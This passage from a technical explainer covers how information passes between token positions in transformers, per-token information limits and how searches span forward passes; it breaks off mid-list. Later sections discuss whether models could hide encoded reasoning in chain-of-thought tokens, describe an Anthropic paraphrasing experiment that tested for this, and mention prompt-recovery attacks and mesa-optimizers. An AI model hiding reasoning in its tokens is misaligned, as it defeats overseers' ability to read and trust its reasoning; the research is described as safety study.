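# How information moves between token positions in autoregressive transformers, and what the sampled token limits

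## How a transformer passes information from one token position to the next

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. With an autoregressive model, a program picks one piece according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the network again on the longer text, so the output grows from left to right.

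A transformer computes many intermediate results that never appear in its output, and its architecture determines which of them later token positions can use. Roughly, a result computed at one layer can reach later positions only at higher layers, and information at the top layer can return to the bottom only as a sampled token. This limits how long a chain of dependent steps the network can carry out without writing out intermediate results.

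### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A token is a word or a fragment of a word from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Vaswani and colleagues used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens shared between English and German. A position is a place in the token sequence, counted from the left, and x(i) is the token at position i.

The network first looks up a learned vector for each token, called its embedding, and marks it with the token's position. The vector then passes through a stack of L layers, numbered from the bottom. In the 2017 model, the vector had 512 numbers, and the part that generates the output had six layers. The hidden state h(i, l) is the vector at position i after layer l, and h(i, 0) is the embedding that enters the first layer.

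Each layer has an attention sublayer and a feed-forward sublayer. Positions exchange information only in the attention sublayer. The feed-forward sublayer processes each position separately, using the same weights for all of them. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introductory guide, puts the feed-forward share of a model's parameters at about two-thirds, so most of the weights process one position at a time. Both sublayers add their result to the vector they received instead of replacing it (a residual connection), which lets information from low layers reach higher ones more or less intact.

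Attention works like a soft lookup. From the state at each position, learned matrices produce three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update position j, the sublayer takes the dot product of j's query with the key of every position up to j, scales the scores and converts them into weights that add up to one. If q(j) is the query, k(i) a key and d the length of a key, then

weight of i for j = exp(q(j)·k(i)/√d) ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all positions up to j)

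The result is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. A mask sets the scores of all positions to the right of j to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero, so position j receives no information from later positions. In practice, each layer runs several of these lookups, called heads, in parallel (eight in the 2017 model). Adding heads lets a layer do more lookups at once but doesn't increase the number of layers.

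After the last layer, a final matrix turns h(i, L) into one score per vocabulary entry, and the scores become p(i), the probability distribution for the token at position i+1. A forward pass is one run through all L layers, ending in such a distribution. During generation, processing each new token requires the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Software keeps these for each layer in a memory store called the KV cache to avoid recomputing them.

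### The two channels

Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, write down all the traffic between positions in two lines:

Attention channel: h(i, l) → h(j, l+1), for every i ≤ j

Token channel: h(i, L) → p(i) → x(i+1) → h(i+1, 0)

Layer l+1 at position j takes input from the outputs of layer l at all positions up to and including j. The input from position j itself is the ordinary step up the stack. In the token channel, the top state determines the probabilities for the next token. The program samples a token from them, and that token's embedding becomes the bottom state at the next position. With a vocabulary of 100,000, this channel carries at most about 17 bits per token, whereas the hidden state is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers.

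Layer l+1 computes its keys and values at position i from h(i, l), the output of the layer below. The keys and values therefore belong to the same layer that reads them, but their content comes from one layer down. That content also includes information from further down, as far as the residual connections have carried it up into h(i, l). Published descriptions of this wiring seem to disagree by one layer, but they differ only in whether they count hidden states or keys. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, write that a state can draw on past states only from lower layers. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) write that attention connects positions only at the same depth. A common shorthand is that later positions can read "lower or equal layers".

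Layer l+1 at position j cannot receive the output of layer l+1 at an earlier position, meaning the result of the attention and feed-forward steps there. Fan and colleagues describe this as a submodule never having access to its own output.

### Four layers and three positions

The hidden states of a four-layer transformer at three token positions can be drawn as a grid of fifteen cells, with one hidden state in each. The grid has a column for each position and five rows, with the embeddings in row 0 at the bottom and the layers in rows 1 to 4 above it. In this example, the user supplied the token at position 1 and the model sampled the other two.

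The simplest path goes straight up one column, from h(1, 0) through h(1, 1), h(1, 2) and h(1, 3) to h(1, 4). A path can also climb diagonally, from h(1, 0) to h(2, 1) to h(3, 2). It can also skip columns: h(3, 2) reads h(1, 1) directly, and would do so even if ten thousand tokens lay between them. A path can combine these moves freely. Ten different paths lead from h(1, 0) to h(3, 4). They differ in where they move right, but all have exactly four upward steps.

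Information cannot move directly from one hidden state to another in the same layer, as from h(1, 2) to h(2, 2), or in a lower layer, as from h(1, 3) to h(2, 1). It also cannot move to an earlier position.

The table shows how many steps a result that first appears in h(1, 2) needs to reach each of the other cells through attention.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
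| Layer 4 | 2 steps | 2 steps | 2 steps |
| Layer 3 | 1 step | 1 step | 1 step |
| Layer 2 | the result | out of reach | out of reach |
| Layer 1 | computed before it | out of reach | out of reach |
| Embedding | computed before it | out of reach | out of reach |

Distance to the right costs nothing, and position 3 is in no better position than position 2 for having come later.

States in the top row, such as h(1, 4), are not passed to later positions through attention. There is no layer 5 to read h(1, 4), and the KV cache does not contain it because the keys and values of layer 4 are computed from h(1, 3). The network uses h(1, 4) only to compute p(1), from which the token x(2) is sampled. That token enters the network at h(2, 0), at the bottom of the second column, and the layers above can then process it. So h(1, 4) affects position 3 only through its influence on which token is sampled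 as x(2).

### At most L steps without a token

Every arrow in the attention channel raises the layer number by exactly one. A path starts no lower than row 0 and ends no higher than row L, so a path that does not go through a sampled token has at most L upward steps. This bound on silent computation does not depend on the number of positions. A text of a million tokens gives the network far more parallel work than a text of ten, but the longest such path is still L steps.

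Arora (2022), in *Some intuitions about transformers*, has a homely version: a model with 12 layers has 12 chances to decide what information to move around, even if it has 144 heads in total. (A layer is itself several operations in a row, so an exact count of serial steps comes out as some multiple of L.)

In a transformer with L layers, a path that passes through k sampled tokens can have up to (k+1)·L upward steps, because each token lets the path start again at the bottom layer. This limit grows as the model generates more text.

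The bound restricts the length of a chain, but many problems that look like long chains have short solutions. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, give the example of parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The obvious method reads the string one digit at a time and flips a bit at each 1, which takes n steps for n digits. A transformer can instead combine neighbouring digits into pairs in its first layer, pairs into fours in its second, and so on, which takes log₂ n layers, or ten layers for 1,024 digits. Mozer and colleagues also cite a proof that a number of layers proportional to log n is enough for the regular languages, a whole class of simple pattern-recognition problems. They add that the proof shows such solutions exist, but not whether training finds them.

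The bound matters when each step depends on the outcome of the one before and there is no known way to merge the steps. Running a computer program is an example, because a conditional statement can't be evaluated until its variable has a value, and that value may depend on an earlier conditional. Fan and colleagues trained small transformers on programs of 100 random statements. By their account, each time a statement changes a variable, the new value sits one layer higher than the old one, and after enough changes the model runs out of layers. With three variables, a four-layer transformer got 33.7% right and an eight-layer one got 47.4%. With five variables, the deeper model did worse, getting 29.1% right compared with 37.5% for the four-layer one. The failures are consistent with the bound, but depth alone can't explain them, because then doubling it would have helped in both cases. The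 models were also very small by present standards.

### Why the rule exists

During generation, the rule seems wasteful. Xiong and colleagues point out that every layer at the preceding position has finished before the first layer starts on the next position. The deep layers' results are in memory, but the early layers, which could benefit most from them, cannot access them.

In *information flow in transformers*, the blogger nostalgebraist explains the reason by describing the network as a program function that runs once for every position, with all the runs sharing a memory. The memory has numbered blocks, one per layer (around 10 in a small transformer, 100 or more in a very large one), and each block has a cell for each position. The function can access the memory only through one instruction, which writes to its own cell in a block and then reads that block's cells for all positions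 up to and including its own. It must use this instruction exactly once per block, in order. The blocks are usually called keys and values, and their contents during generation are the KV cache.

When the function reads a later block, it gets the results of more computation but has less of its own computation left to use them. Each run writes to block 0 before it has read anything, so block 0 holds facts about single words, computed without using the rest of the text. Suppose the function reaches block 4 when it is 20% finished and block 16 when it is 80% finished. Block 16 can hold results that took four times as much computation as those in block 4, but the function reads them with 20% of its own computation left, rather than 80%.

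During training, the whole text exists in advance, so the computer can run the same program at every position in parallel instead of waiting for each token. It starts one copy of the function for each position and runs the copies in step. All of them write to block 0, then all of them read from it, and then they move on to block 1. By the time a copy reads from an earlier position, the copy at that position has written the data that the later copy needs. The outputs are the same as if the copies had run one after another, so what the network learns in parallel training carries over to generation.

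If layer 1 at each position could read the top layer at the position before, which the rule forbids, the first copy would have to finish before the second could start. Training a 32-layer model on a text of 4,096 tokens would then mean computing 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 layers one after another, instead of the usual 32. The total arithmetic would be about the same, but the chips that train these models are fast because they do many calculations at once, and this arrangement would leave them mostly idle. nostalgebraist thinks that parallel training accounts for most or even all of transformers' advantage over earlier designs.

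Mozer and colleagues make the stronger claim that any way around this requires a tradeoff. If a network carries a state forward indefinitely and updates it by an arbitrary function at every token, each update has to wait for the one before, so training can't run in parallel along the text. Engineers have built transformers that return deep states to early layers, starting with the Feedback Transformer of Fan and colleagues, but each design has to give up some parallelism or approximate the feedback.

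### How a recurrent network differs

Before 2017, the standard networks for text were recurrent neural networks (RNNs). *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) describes an RNN layer as a function of two inputs, the current token's representation from the layer below and the layer's own state from the previous token. The function outputs a representation for the layer above and a new state for the next token.

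On the grid, this adds an arrow that a transformer lacks, from layer l at position t−1 to layer l at position t. One such arrow per layer is enough to remove the L-step bound. The network can then transform a state at every token for as long as the text continues, even if it has only one layer and no arrow from the top back to the bottom.

Vaswani and colleagues set out to avoid recurrence because it "precludes parallelization within training examples". *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a tutorial, explains that a recurrent network can embed all the tokens at once but must compute its hidden states one after another, so training time grows in proportion to the length of the text. Vaswani and colleagues calculate that a recurrent layer needs a number of sequential operations proportional to the length n, while an attention layer needs a constant number. However, attention compares every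 position with every other, so its total computation grows with n².

An RNN also has to fit everything it might need later into a fixed-size state and preserve it through every update, while a transformer can look up earlier information when it needs it. Mozer and colleagues recall that researchers in the 1990s struggled to make RNNs retain one piece of information across a long gap, and that the same problem is trivial for a transformer because it can go back to the original token.

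Oren and colleagues argue that a transformer is a kind of RNN whose state is the KV cache, which grows by one entry per token. With the cache written as the state, their equation for a transformer layer has the same form as the one for an RNN layer. This describes the memory fairly but obscures a difference in serial depth. An RNN transforms its old state to produce the new one, whereas a transformer layer leaves its old cache entries unchanged and adds a new one. The layer computes that new entry from its input at the current position, which was complete before the layer read the older entries. So however many entries layer l's cache holds, each is the result of at most l−1 layers of computation since the last sampled token on its path.

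### What the cache preserves

The keys and values from every layer persist after each token, and the new position attends to them. People sometimes say that a language model forgets everything after each token and rereads the whole text to produce the next one, but this is wrong as a description of the software. Software can also keep the keys and values from one turn of a conversation to the next. The blog post *KV Cache Invalidation* says chat products and coding agents rarely edit earlier messages because an edit makes everything cached after it useless. In the grid, if someone changes the token at position 2, column 1 remains valid, but every column from the second onwards may have read the old token and must be recomputed.

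The text determines the network's calculation, so a program that discarded the cache and rebuilt it from the text would get the same numbers, apart from rounding. The cache saves recomputation but holds no extra information that could differ between two runs over the same tokens.

Although the cache persists, the network can't pick up at the next token where it left off. Suppose a 32-layer model computes a result in layer 30 at position 500. Position 501 starts at layer 1 with only the embedding of its own token, and its first 30 layers run without access to the result. Layer 31 can read it, so only layers 31 and 32 can use it. The same limit applies at every later position. To use the result before layer 31, the network has to derive it again in lower layers or write it into the text.

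Mozer and colleagues illustrate this with a man who takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. When asked about his footwear, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an answer that assumed a river bank. When then asked whether he would find a cash machine at this bank, it answered that this was highly likely. Their explanation draws on experiments with another model, Gemma2-9B, in which Lepori and colleagues found that the hidden state at an ambiguous word mixed both meanings in the shallow layers and settled on one only deep in the network. The early layers at later words therefore have no access to the settled meaning and can fall back on the usual association of banks with cash machines. This explanation is plausible, but nobody traced the mechanism in Gemini. Mozer and colleagues also say that newer and stronger models make the error much less often. If those models are ordinary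 transformers, their early layers have the same limit on what they can read, so presumably the models settle the meaning in earlier layers or have learned better ways to look it up.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

When a user submits a prompt, all its tokens are known, just as in training. The software therefore runs all the prompt's positions through the network together, layer by layer, and fills the cache in one forward pass, called prefill. The token channel carries no information between the positions of a prompt, because the user has already chosen the tokens. The network produces a top state at each position, but the program uses only the last one, to sample the first token of the answer. The others don't affect anything that follows, so the software can skip computing them.

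The longest chain of dependent computation leading to the first generated token has L steps up through the layers, whether the prompt has ten tokens or 10,000.

During generation, the software runs the newest token through all the layers, adds its keys and values to the cache, samples the next token and repeats. The attention channel works as before, but the token channel is now also in use, and the longest chain can grow by L steps with every token.

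When a model receives a prompt together with a thousand-token answer it previously generated, one parallel pass through its L layers reproduces all the hidden states that originally took a thousand passes to compute. One pass is enough because the tokens, which the model had to choose one at a time during generation, are now part of the input. Without the intermediate tokens, the next forward pass would have only L layers in which to work out whatever they recorded.

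## How much a single sampled token can carry

A computation that needs more than L steps has to go through the token channel, perhaps many times, and each time it can pass only one token to the bottom layer. The number of bits in a token is easy to count but harder to interpret, because the network computes each token from text that later positions can also read.

### The ceiling and the size of a hidden state

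A sender who picks one symbol from a list of N can distinguish at most N messages, which amounts to log₂ N bits. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the limit is about 16.6 bits per token. Doubling the vocabulary adds only one bit. Adding more tokens helps more, since n tokens can form 100,000ⁿ different sequences and so carry up to about 16.6 × n bits.

A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits of memory. With a vocabulary of 100,000, it would take nearly 4,000 tokens to carry that many bits. But most of those bit patterns never occur. The tokens up to a position determine its hidden states, so at position 10 a given layer can produce at most 100,000¹⁰ different vectors, or 166 bits' worth. Later layers also can't reliably distinguish two vectors that differ only in the last digit of one number.

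*Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026), a proposal to pass the output of software tools to language models as vectors instead of text, uses a more careful count:

capacity of a vector = d × log₂ B

Here d is the effective number of dimensions and B is the number of distinguishable levels in each. A hidden state with 200 such dimensions and four levels in each could carry 400 bits, which is far below 65,536 bits but 24 times the ceiling for a token. Even 17 dimensions with two levels each could carry slightly more than a token. The hidden state can therefore almost certainly carry more than a token, but its memory size is a poor guide to how much more. The usable amount also depends on how well one network encodes the information and how well the other reads it.

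### Most tokens leave little choice

The ceiling assumes that the network is free to pick any token, with all of them equally likely. In practice its output has to remain readable text. After "on the other", the next word is usually "hand", whatever the network has computed. The standard measure of the remaining choice is the entropy of the next-token distribution:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p, summed over the vocabulary

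A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 97% and 3% has an entropy of 0.19 bits.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured token entropy for Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, on two years of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Of more than a million tokens, 50.64% had an entropy below 0.01, and 20% had an entropy above 0.672. The paper doesn't state the base of its logarithms. If they are natural logarithms, as is usual, 0.672 is about 0.97 bits, so 80% of the tokens had less entropy than a fair coin toss, which has 1 bit.

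The high-entropy tokens were mostly words that set the direction of the next step, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose". The low-entropy ones were often word endings, fragments of code or parts of mathematical expressions. When Wang and colleagues varied how randomly each group was sampled, moderately more randomness at the high-entropy tokens improved the scores, whereas more randomness at the others could turn the output into nonsense. Reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards correct answers, left the pattern mostly in place. After they trained Qwen3-14B this way, about 87% of its high-entropy positions were ones that had also been high-entropy before this training.

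*Shorthand for Thought* (Zhao, Land and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for 115 million tokens of reasoning by QwQ-32B, another Alibaba model. Tokens outside common stock phrases averaged 1.27 bits of entropy, about 7% of the 17.2-bit ceiling for a vocabulary of roughly 150,000. Within stock phrases, the tokens after the first had even less entropy, by a third in two-token phrases and by 79% in phrases of 16 tokens or more. QwQ-32B wrote an average of about 10,000 tokens per problem across five mathematics benchmarks. Because entropies add up along a text, a solution of that length would contain about 13,000 bits of choice at 1.27 bits per token, compared with a ceiling of 172,000.

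In *Cliff Tokens* (2026), a study of single tokens that trigger wrong answers, 96.85% of the tokens sampled from Qwen3-8B were the model's top-ranked choice, so random sampling changed only about one token in 32. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports that, across 45.9 million tokens from three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contribute almost nothing to the total entropy.

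Some of the remaining choice concerns wording more than content. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separate the choice between connective and content from the choice of a particular connective or a particular piece of content. If s is the probability that the next token is a connective or formatting, the entropy splits exactly:

H = H(s) + s × H(which connective) + (1 − s) × H(which content)

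H(s) is the entropy of the yes-or-no choice. In models with mathematical pretraining or distillation, connectives and formatting accounted for 26 to 41% of the high-entropy positions, so raw entropy overstates how freely these models choose content. But a connective can affect what comes next. In one distilled reasoning model, Papamichalis and Ruane found that the choice of connective carried about 1.2 bits of information about the first content token after it.

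*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds no consensus among researchers on whether high entropy marks a real fork in the reasoning or just uncertainty. Entropy is also a flawed measure of how useful a token is, because it measures the network's uncertainty after the top layer. A digit that the model has computed with certainty has zero entropy, even though the early layers at the next position may be able to get it only from the sampled token.

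### Why a predictable token still helps

Standard information theory seems to imply that a model gains nothing by writing down its intermediate results:

1. The weights and the tokens up to position i determine every hidden state up to that position. An observer with the weights, the text and unlimited computing power could calculate them all.
2. That observer has no uncertainty about the hidden states, so the next token can't tell them anything new about those states.
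3. Under greedy decoding, where the program always picks the most probable token, the observer can predict the next token too. Its conditional entropy is zero. Under random sampling, the token does add information, but only about the outcome of the random draw.

Yet models solve far more problems when they write out their steps, because the early layers at the next position have very little computing power compared with this observer.

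Suppose a 32-layer model reads "17 × 24 =" and finishes the multiplication in layer 25. The first 25 layers at later positions can't read the result. If the model writes "408" as a token, all 32 layers can use it for the next step. An observer could have worked out the token from the text, but it gives the early layers a result they couldn't have computed themselves.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure of information that depends on what the reader can compute. In their example, an enemy's coded messages are intercepted. By Shannon's definition, the messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could break the code, but they are almost useless to a reader who can't.

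Let V be the set of prediction methods available to the reader. Each method f takes an input X and assigns probabilities to the possible values of the unknown Y. Then:

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[X](Y) that any f in V can achieve

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|nothing) − H_V(Y|X)

The first line gives the reader's remaining uncertainty about Y after using the best available method. The second gives the usable information, which is how much X reduces that uncertainty. If V contains every possible function, I_V equals Shannon's mutual information.

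By the data processing inequality, no calculation on X can increase its Shannon information about Y. Xu and colleagues show that a calculation can increase usable information. For example, decrypting a message raises its usable information from about zero to a great deal.

In a transformer, X could be the text so far, Y the last digit of an answer, and V the functions that one forward pass can compute. If the full calculation doesn't fit into one pass, and one pass can do no better than treat all ten digits as equally likely, then H_V is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits with or without the text, and the text contains no usable information about the digit. If the model instead completes half the calculation, writes down the result, and can finish the other half in the next pass, H_V given the longer text drops to zero, and the usable information rises to 3.3 bits. An observer with unlimited computation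 could have extracted all 3.3 bits from the original text.

The ceiling of 16.6 bits still limits how many different messages a token can send, but not how much work a message can save. For example, a key short enough to fit into one token could make a long coded message readable to a reader who can't try all the keys.

### What sampling discards

Before the program draws a token, the network assigns a probability to every entry in the vocabulary. Suppose it gives 45% to "left", 40% to "right" and 15% to "back", and the program draws "right". The early layers at the next position receive the embedding of "right", which doesn't show that "left" was slightly more likely or that "back" was a distant third. The top layer can still attend to the state just below the top at the earlier position, so the model keeps some information about the alternatives, but the early layers would have to work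 out the ranking again.

The full next-token distribution carries much more information than the one token sampled from it. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) describes a system that learns to reconstruct a hidden prompt from this distribution, or from only its highest probabilities. Even when the model's operator reveals only text, an attacker can recover enough of the distribution from the output to reconstruct the prompt.

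The final matrix turns the 4,096 numbers of the top hidden state into 100,000 scores, so the scores can vary in at most 4,096 independent directions. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and Morris (2025) use this limit to compress next-token distributions without loss, then combine the distributions from several generation steps to recover hidden prompts more successfully. The probabilities preserve most of the information in the top hidden state, so nearly all the loss happens when the program draws a single token.

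These attacks show that the distribution contains the information, but not that the model would benefit from having it back. Later positions can attend to the prompt directly, so the model doesn't need to reconstruct it. The ranking of the alternatives is more valuable because it took all L layers to compute. Tirosh and colleagues give this as one reason for their design, which feeds the distribution back to the bottom layer.

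### Whether tokens carry more than their plain meaning

A model could also use tokens to carry information that a human reader wouldn't notice. It might choose a bulleted list to record one result and a numbered list to record another, then use the difference later in its reasoning. A long solution with thousands of bits of choice would have room for such a code even if most of its tokens were predictable.

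In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue that people should think of reasoning tokens as the stored state of a computation, not as an explanation of it. They compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word before each reset. The person might do several calculations in their head and write only the last result, or use abbreviations that an onlooker would misread.

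Their other example uses the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each number from the earlier ones. It could leave some out and recompute them when needed, which would leave the written sequence incomplete. It could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads them back. The output would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which would work just as well but mislead anyone who took the numbers literally.

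These examples show that readable text can hide how a computation works, but not that language models do this. Levy and colleagues suggest that training on human text may push models to use words with their ordinary meanings, but they leave the question open. They also call the tokens the only carrier of state between steps, which is true in the sense that the tokens determine everything else. But later positions in a transformer can also use attention to read results that the model never wrote down, and the person at the whiteboard has no equivalent.

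A dense code would also have to be readable. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) examines how compactly text can store the state of a task for a model to read later. By bit count, states of 110 to 281 bits would fit into 7 to 17 tokens. In the experiments, the model needed about 20 tokens of ordinary language per component of the state to decode it reliably. A compact code cut this to about 10.5 tokens, but the model read it less reliably.

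In a 2025 Anthropic study, *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, Fabien Roger looked directly for hidden codes. He had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase 10,000 correct math solutions, including the reasoning, from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He then trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, which had not yet learned to reason this way, on the paraphrases and another copy on the originals. If the original wording contained a useful code, paraphrasing should damage it, and the model trained on the paraphrases should do worse.

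On the MATH benchmark, with 1,500 samples, the two versions had almost the same accuracy. Roger also trained models to leave the reasoning blank or to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. Both did badly, so the benefit came from the content of the reasoning, not just the extra tokens.

In the Alignment Forum discussion of *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, Roger gave a rough upper limit on the effect of hidden reasoning. If paraphrasing had destroyed at least a fifth of any code, hidden reasoning could account for at most five times the measured gap, or about 7 percentage points. The difference between reasoning and no reasoning was more than 50 points. He said a gap of around 5 points in a future model would make him very concerned.

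The limit depends on how much the paraphrasing changed. One commenter pointed out that if the paraphraser turned every numbered list into a bulleted one, the code would survive in a new form and the model could learn it again. Roger replied that the paraphrases had a more standard style and varied at random, which should have broken at least part of any such code. When he had the solutions paraphrased in separate chunks, which made the style less consistent, the results were slightly worse. The chunks may have broken more of a code, or inconsistent text may just be harder to imitate.

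Paraphrasing a model's reasoning while it is still working would be a more direct test. Roger tried this briefly, but just asking the model to divide its thoughts into blocks lowered its accuracy by 7%, before any paraphrasing. His main experiment also couldn't detect a code based on meaning, such as which facts the model chose to mention, because a good paraphrase preserves those choices. And the solutions came from a model with a fairly generous allowance of reasoning tokens, so it had little need to compress its reasoning. Roger agreed that repeating the experiment with a smaller allowance would be interesting.

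## A search procedure spread over many tokens

A chess program chooses moves by search. It generates possible moves, scores the positions they lead to, keeps the promising ones and repeats. Each round starts from the result of the round before, so a long search can need more dependent steps than a transformer has layers. Programmers usually write search procedures by hand, but training could also produce a network that runs one. To continue a long search from one token to the next, such a network would have to pass its intermediate results through the attention channel or the token channel.

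### Networks that search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is itself such a search, over the network's weights, and the paper calls it the base optimizer. If training produces a network that is also an optimizer, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective.

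The definition concerns the algorithm inside the system, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it doesn't search for anything; its designer did. Similarly, a network might play good moves by applying many learned rules of thumb, without searching. The distinction matters for safety because nobody specifies the mesa-objective directly. In one of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where all the doors are red. It may have learned to reach red things, in which case it would head for some other red object in a maze with blue doors.

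Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They thought a penalty on computing time would make mesa-optimizers less likely, because training would then produce useful heuristics in advance instead of leaving the search to the network. They speculated that the shallowest circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer. But they expected the ability to save and recall intermediate results, as in a recurrent network, to favour mesa-optimizers, since it gives a network more time to finish a computation. A transformer fits this description only in part, because its KV cache adds a lot of memory but no serial depth.

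### Twenty updates in 48 layers

Suppose a model with 48 layers has learned a search in which each update takes six layers. In each update, the model picks a node, finds its neighbours, scores them and selects the next node to visit. One forward pass can perform at most 48 ÷ 6 = 8 updates, ignoring any layers the model uses to read the problem and write the result.

Adding positions doesn't raise the limit of eight updates. Suppose each update takes six layers, so position 100 finishes update 1 in layer 6. Layer 7 at position 101 can read that result and begin update 2, but layer 7 at position 100 also begins update 2, so position 101 is no further ahead. Every position finishes update 8 in layer 48, the last layer, and can't begin update 9. A thousand positions could run a thousand searches in parallel, but each would stop after eight updates.

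A search with 20 updates therefore needs at least three forward passes, with eight, eight and four updates. Between passes, the search state has to return to the bottom layer as text, so the model must write it out twice.

The number of tokens a search needs depends on the size of its state. If it only has to store its current node, out of 1,000, the state is about 10 bits and fits within the 16.6-bit limit of one token. The whole search then takes two tokens besides the answer.

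A best-first search has to remember more. It keeps a list of open nodes, which it has found but not yet explored, and always explores the one with the best score. With 50 open nodes, 10-bit labels and 6-bit scores, the state has

50 × (10 + 6) = 800 bits

Writing this out takes at least 49 tokens if each token carries as much information as the ceiling allows, or 800 if the tokens must also form ordinary prose that leaves one free bit each. The two write-outs together take 98 or 1,600 tokens.

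### Writing a large state in pieces

Each forward pass produces one token, so writing out a state of 49 tokens takes 49 passes. This looks impossible at first, because position 100 completes the state only in layer 48, the top layer, and later positions cannot read that layer to write the remaining tokens.

However, position 101 runs the same weights on the same prompt. It can repeat the eight updates, compute the same 800 bits and write the next piece. Position 102 can do the same for the piece after that. The positions only need to differ in which piece they write, and the network can determine that from the number of tokens already written. The repetition takes no extra time, because the software runs all 48 layers for every token anyway.

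The model can avoid the repetition by stopping the search one update earlier. After seven updates, the state is complete in layer 42 at position 100, and layers 43 to 48 at every later position can read it through attention. These upper layers only have to select a piece of the state and write it, so the lower 42 layers at those positions are free for other work. The 20 updates still fit into three stages of seven, seven and six.

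When all 49 pieces are in the text, layer 1 at the next position can read them directly and the search can resume. The text holds the only copy that the early layers can use, so if the program samples a wrong token for one piece, the next stage starts from a list with a wrong node or score.

### Recording choices instead of the state

The model can write anything from which the next stage can rebuild the state in a few layers, so it doesn't have to write down the state itself.

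A depth-first search follows one branch to its end, then backs up to the last fork with an untried branch. Suppose every fork is two-way and the search always tries left first. The current path then determines the rest of the state, because a right turn means the left branch is finished and a left turn means the right branch is still untried. At the end of a path with 12 forks, the model can record the state in 12 bits, although the tree has 4,096 endpoints. If the search also has to remember the best endpoint so far, it needs another 12 bits.

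A similar trick shortens the 800-bit list. In a best-first search, the open nodes are the neighbours of the explored nodes, minus those already explored. If each update explores one node, the model can write the labels of the eight nodes it has just explored, which takes 80 bits. The next stage looks up all their neighbours and then scores them, doing each step in parallel. Rebuilding the list might take as many layers as one update, but a longer list would not need more. This works if a node's score depends only on the node, but rebuilding takes longer if the score also depends on the route the search took to reach it.

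| What the model writes between stages | Bits | Tokens at the ceiling | Tokens at one free bit each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current node out of 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Path through 12 two-way forks | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Labels of eight explored nodes | 80 | 5 | 80 |
| 50 open nodes with scores | 800 | 49 | 800 |

The number of layers needed to rebuild a state from a record of moves depends on the moves. In a tree, the sequence "left, left, right" is already the address of a node. In a row of cells with the moves "left if possible" and "right if possible", adding up the moves can give the wrong cell, because a move against the end of the row has no effect. Following the moves one by one would take as many steps as there are moves, but *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) shows that two layers are enough.

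Composing permutations is much harder. An example is tracking five cups in a row through a list of shuffles, each of which rearranges the cups in a fixed pattern. The cups have only 120 possible arrangements, so the current one takes 7 bits and fits easily into a token. But a network given only the list must combine all the shuffles, in sequence, to find the arrangement. David Barrington proved in 1986 that this problem is as hard as any in NC¹, a class of problems that circuits can solve with depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length. Complexity theorists widely believe that no fixed number of layers can solve it for lists of every length.

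A transformer can still combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, as with parity, so a list of 1,000 takes about ten rounds. But the number of rounds grows with the length of the list, whereas the row of cells always takes two layers. The model does better if it writes down the cups' arrangement from time to time, even though the list of shuffles already determines it. Searching for a Rubik's cube solution has the same structure, because every turn of a face is a permutation.

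### What L layers provably can't do

The 20-update example assumes that the model has learned no way to merge updates. Proving that no such way exists for a particular problem is hard, and most such proofs depend on unproven conjectures about circuits. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves one such result without these conjectures by counting the information that positions exchange.

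They divide the prompt into segments and give each segment to a player. The players communicate in L epochs, one for each layer. In each epoch:

1. Every player sends everything it knows to the players with earlier segments.
2. Each of those players replies with at most 2Hdp bits for every token in the sender's segment, where H is the number of attention heads, d the dimension of each head and p the number of bits per number.
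3. The sender keeps the replies, while the players with earlier segments forget what the sender told them.

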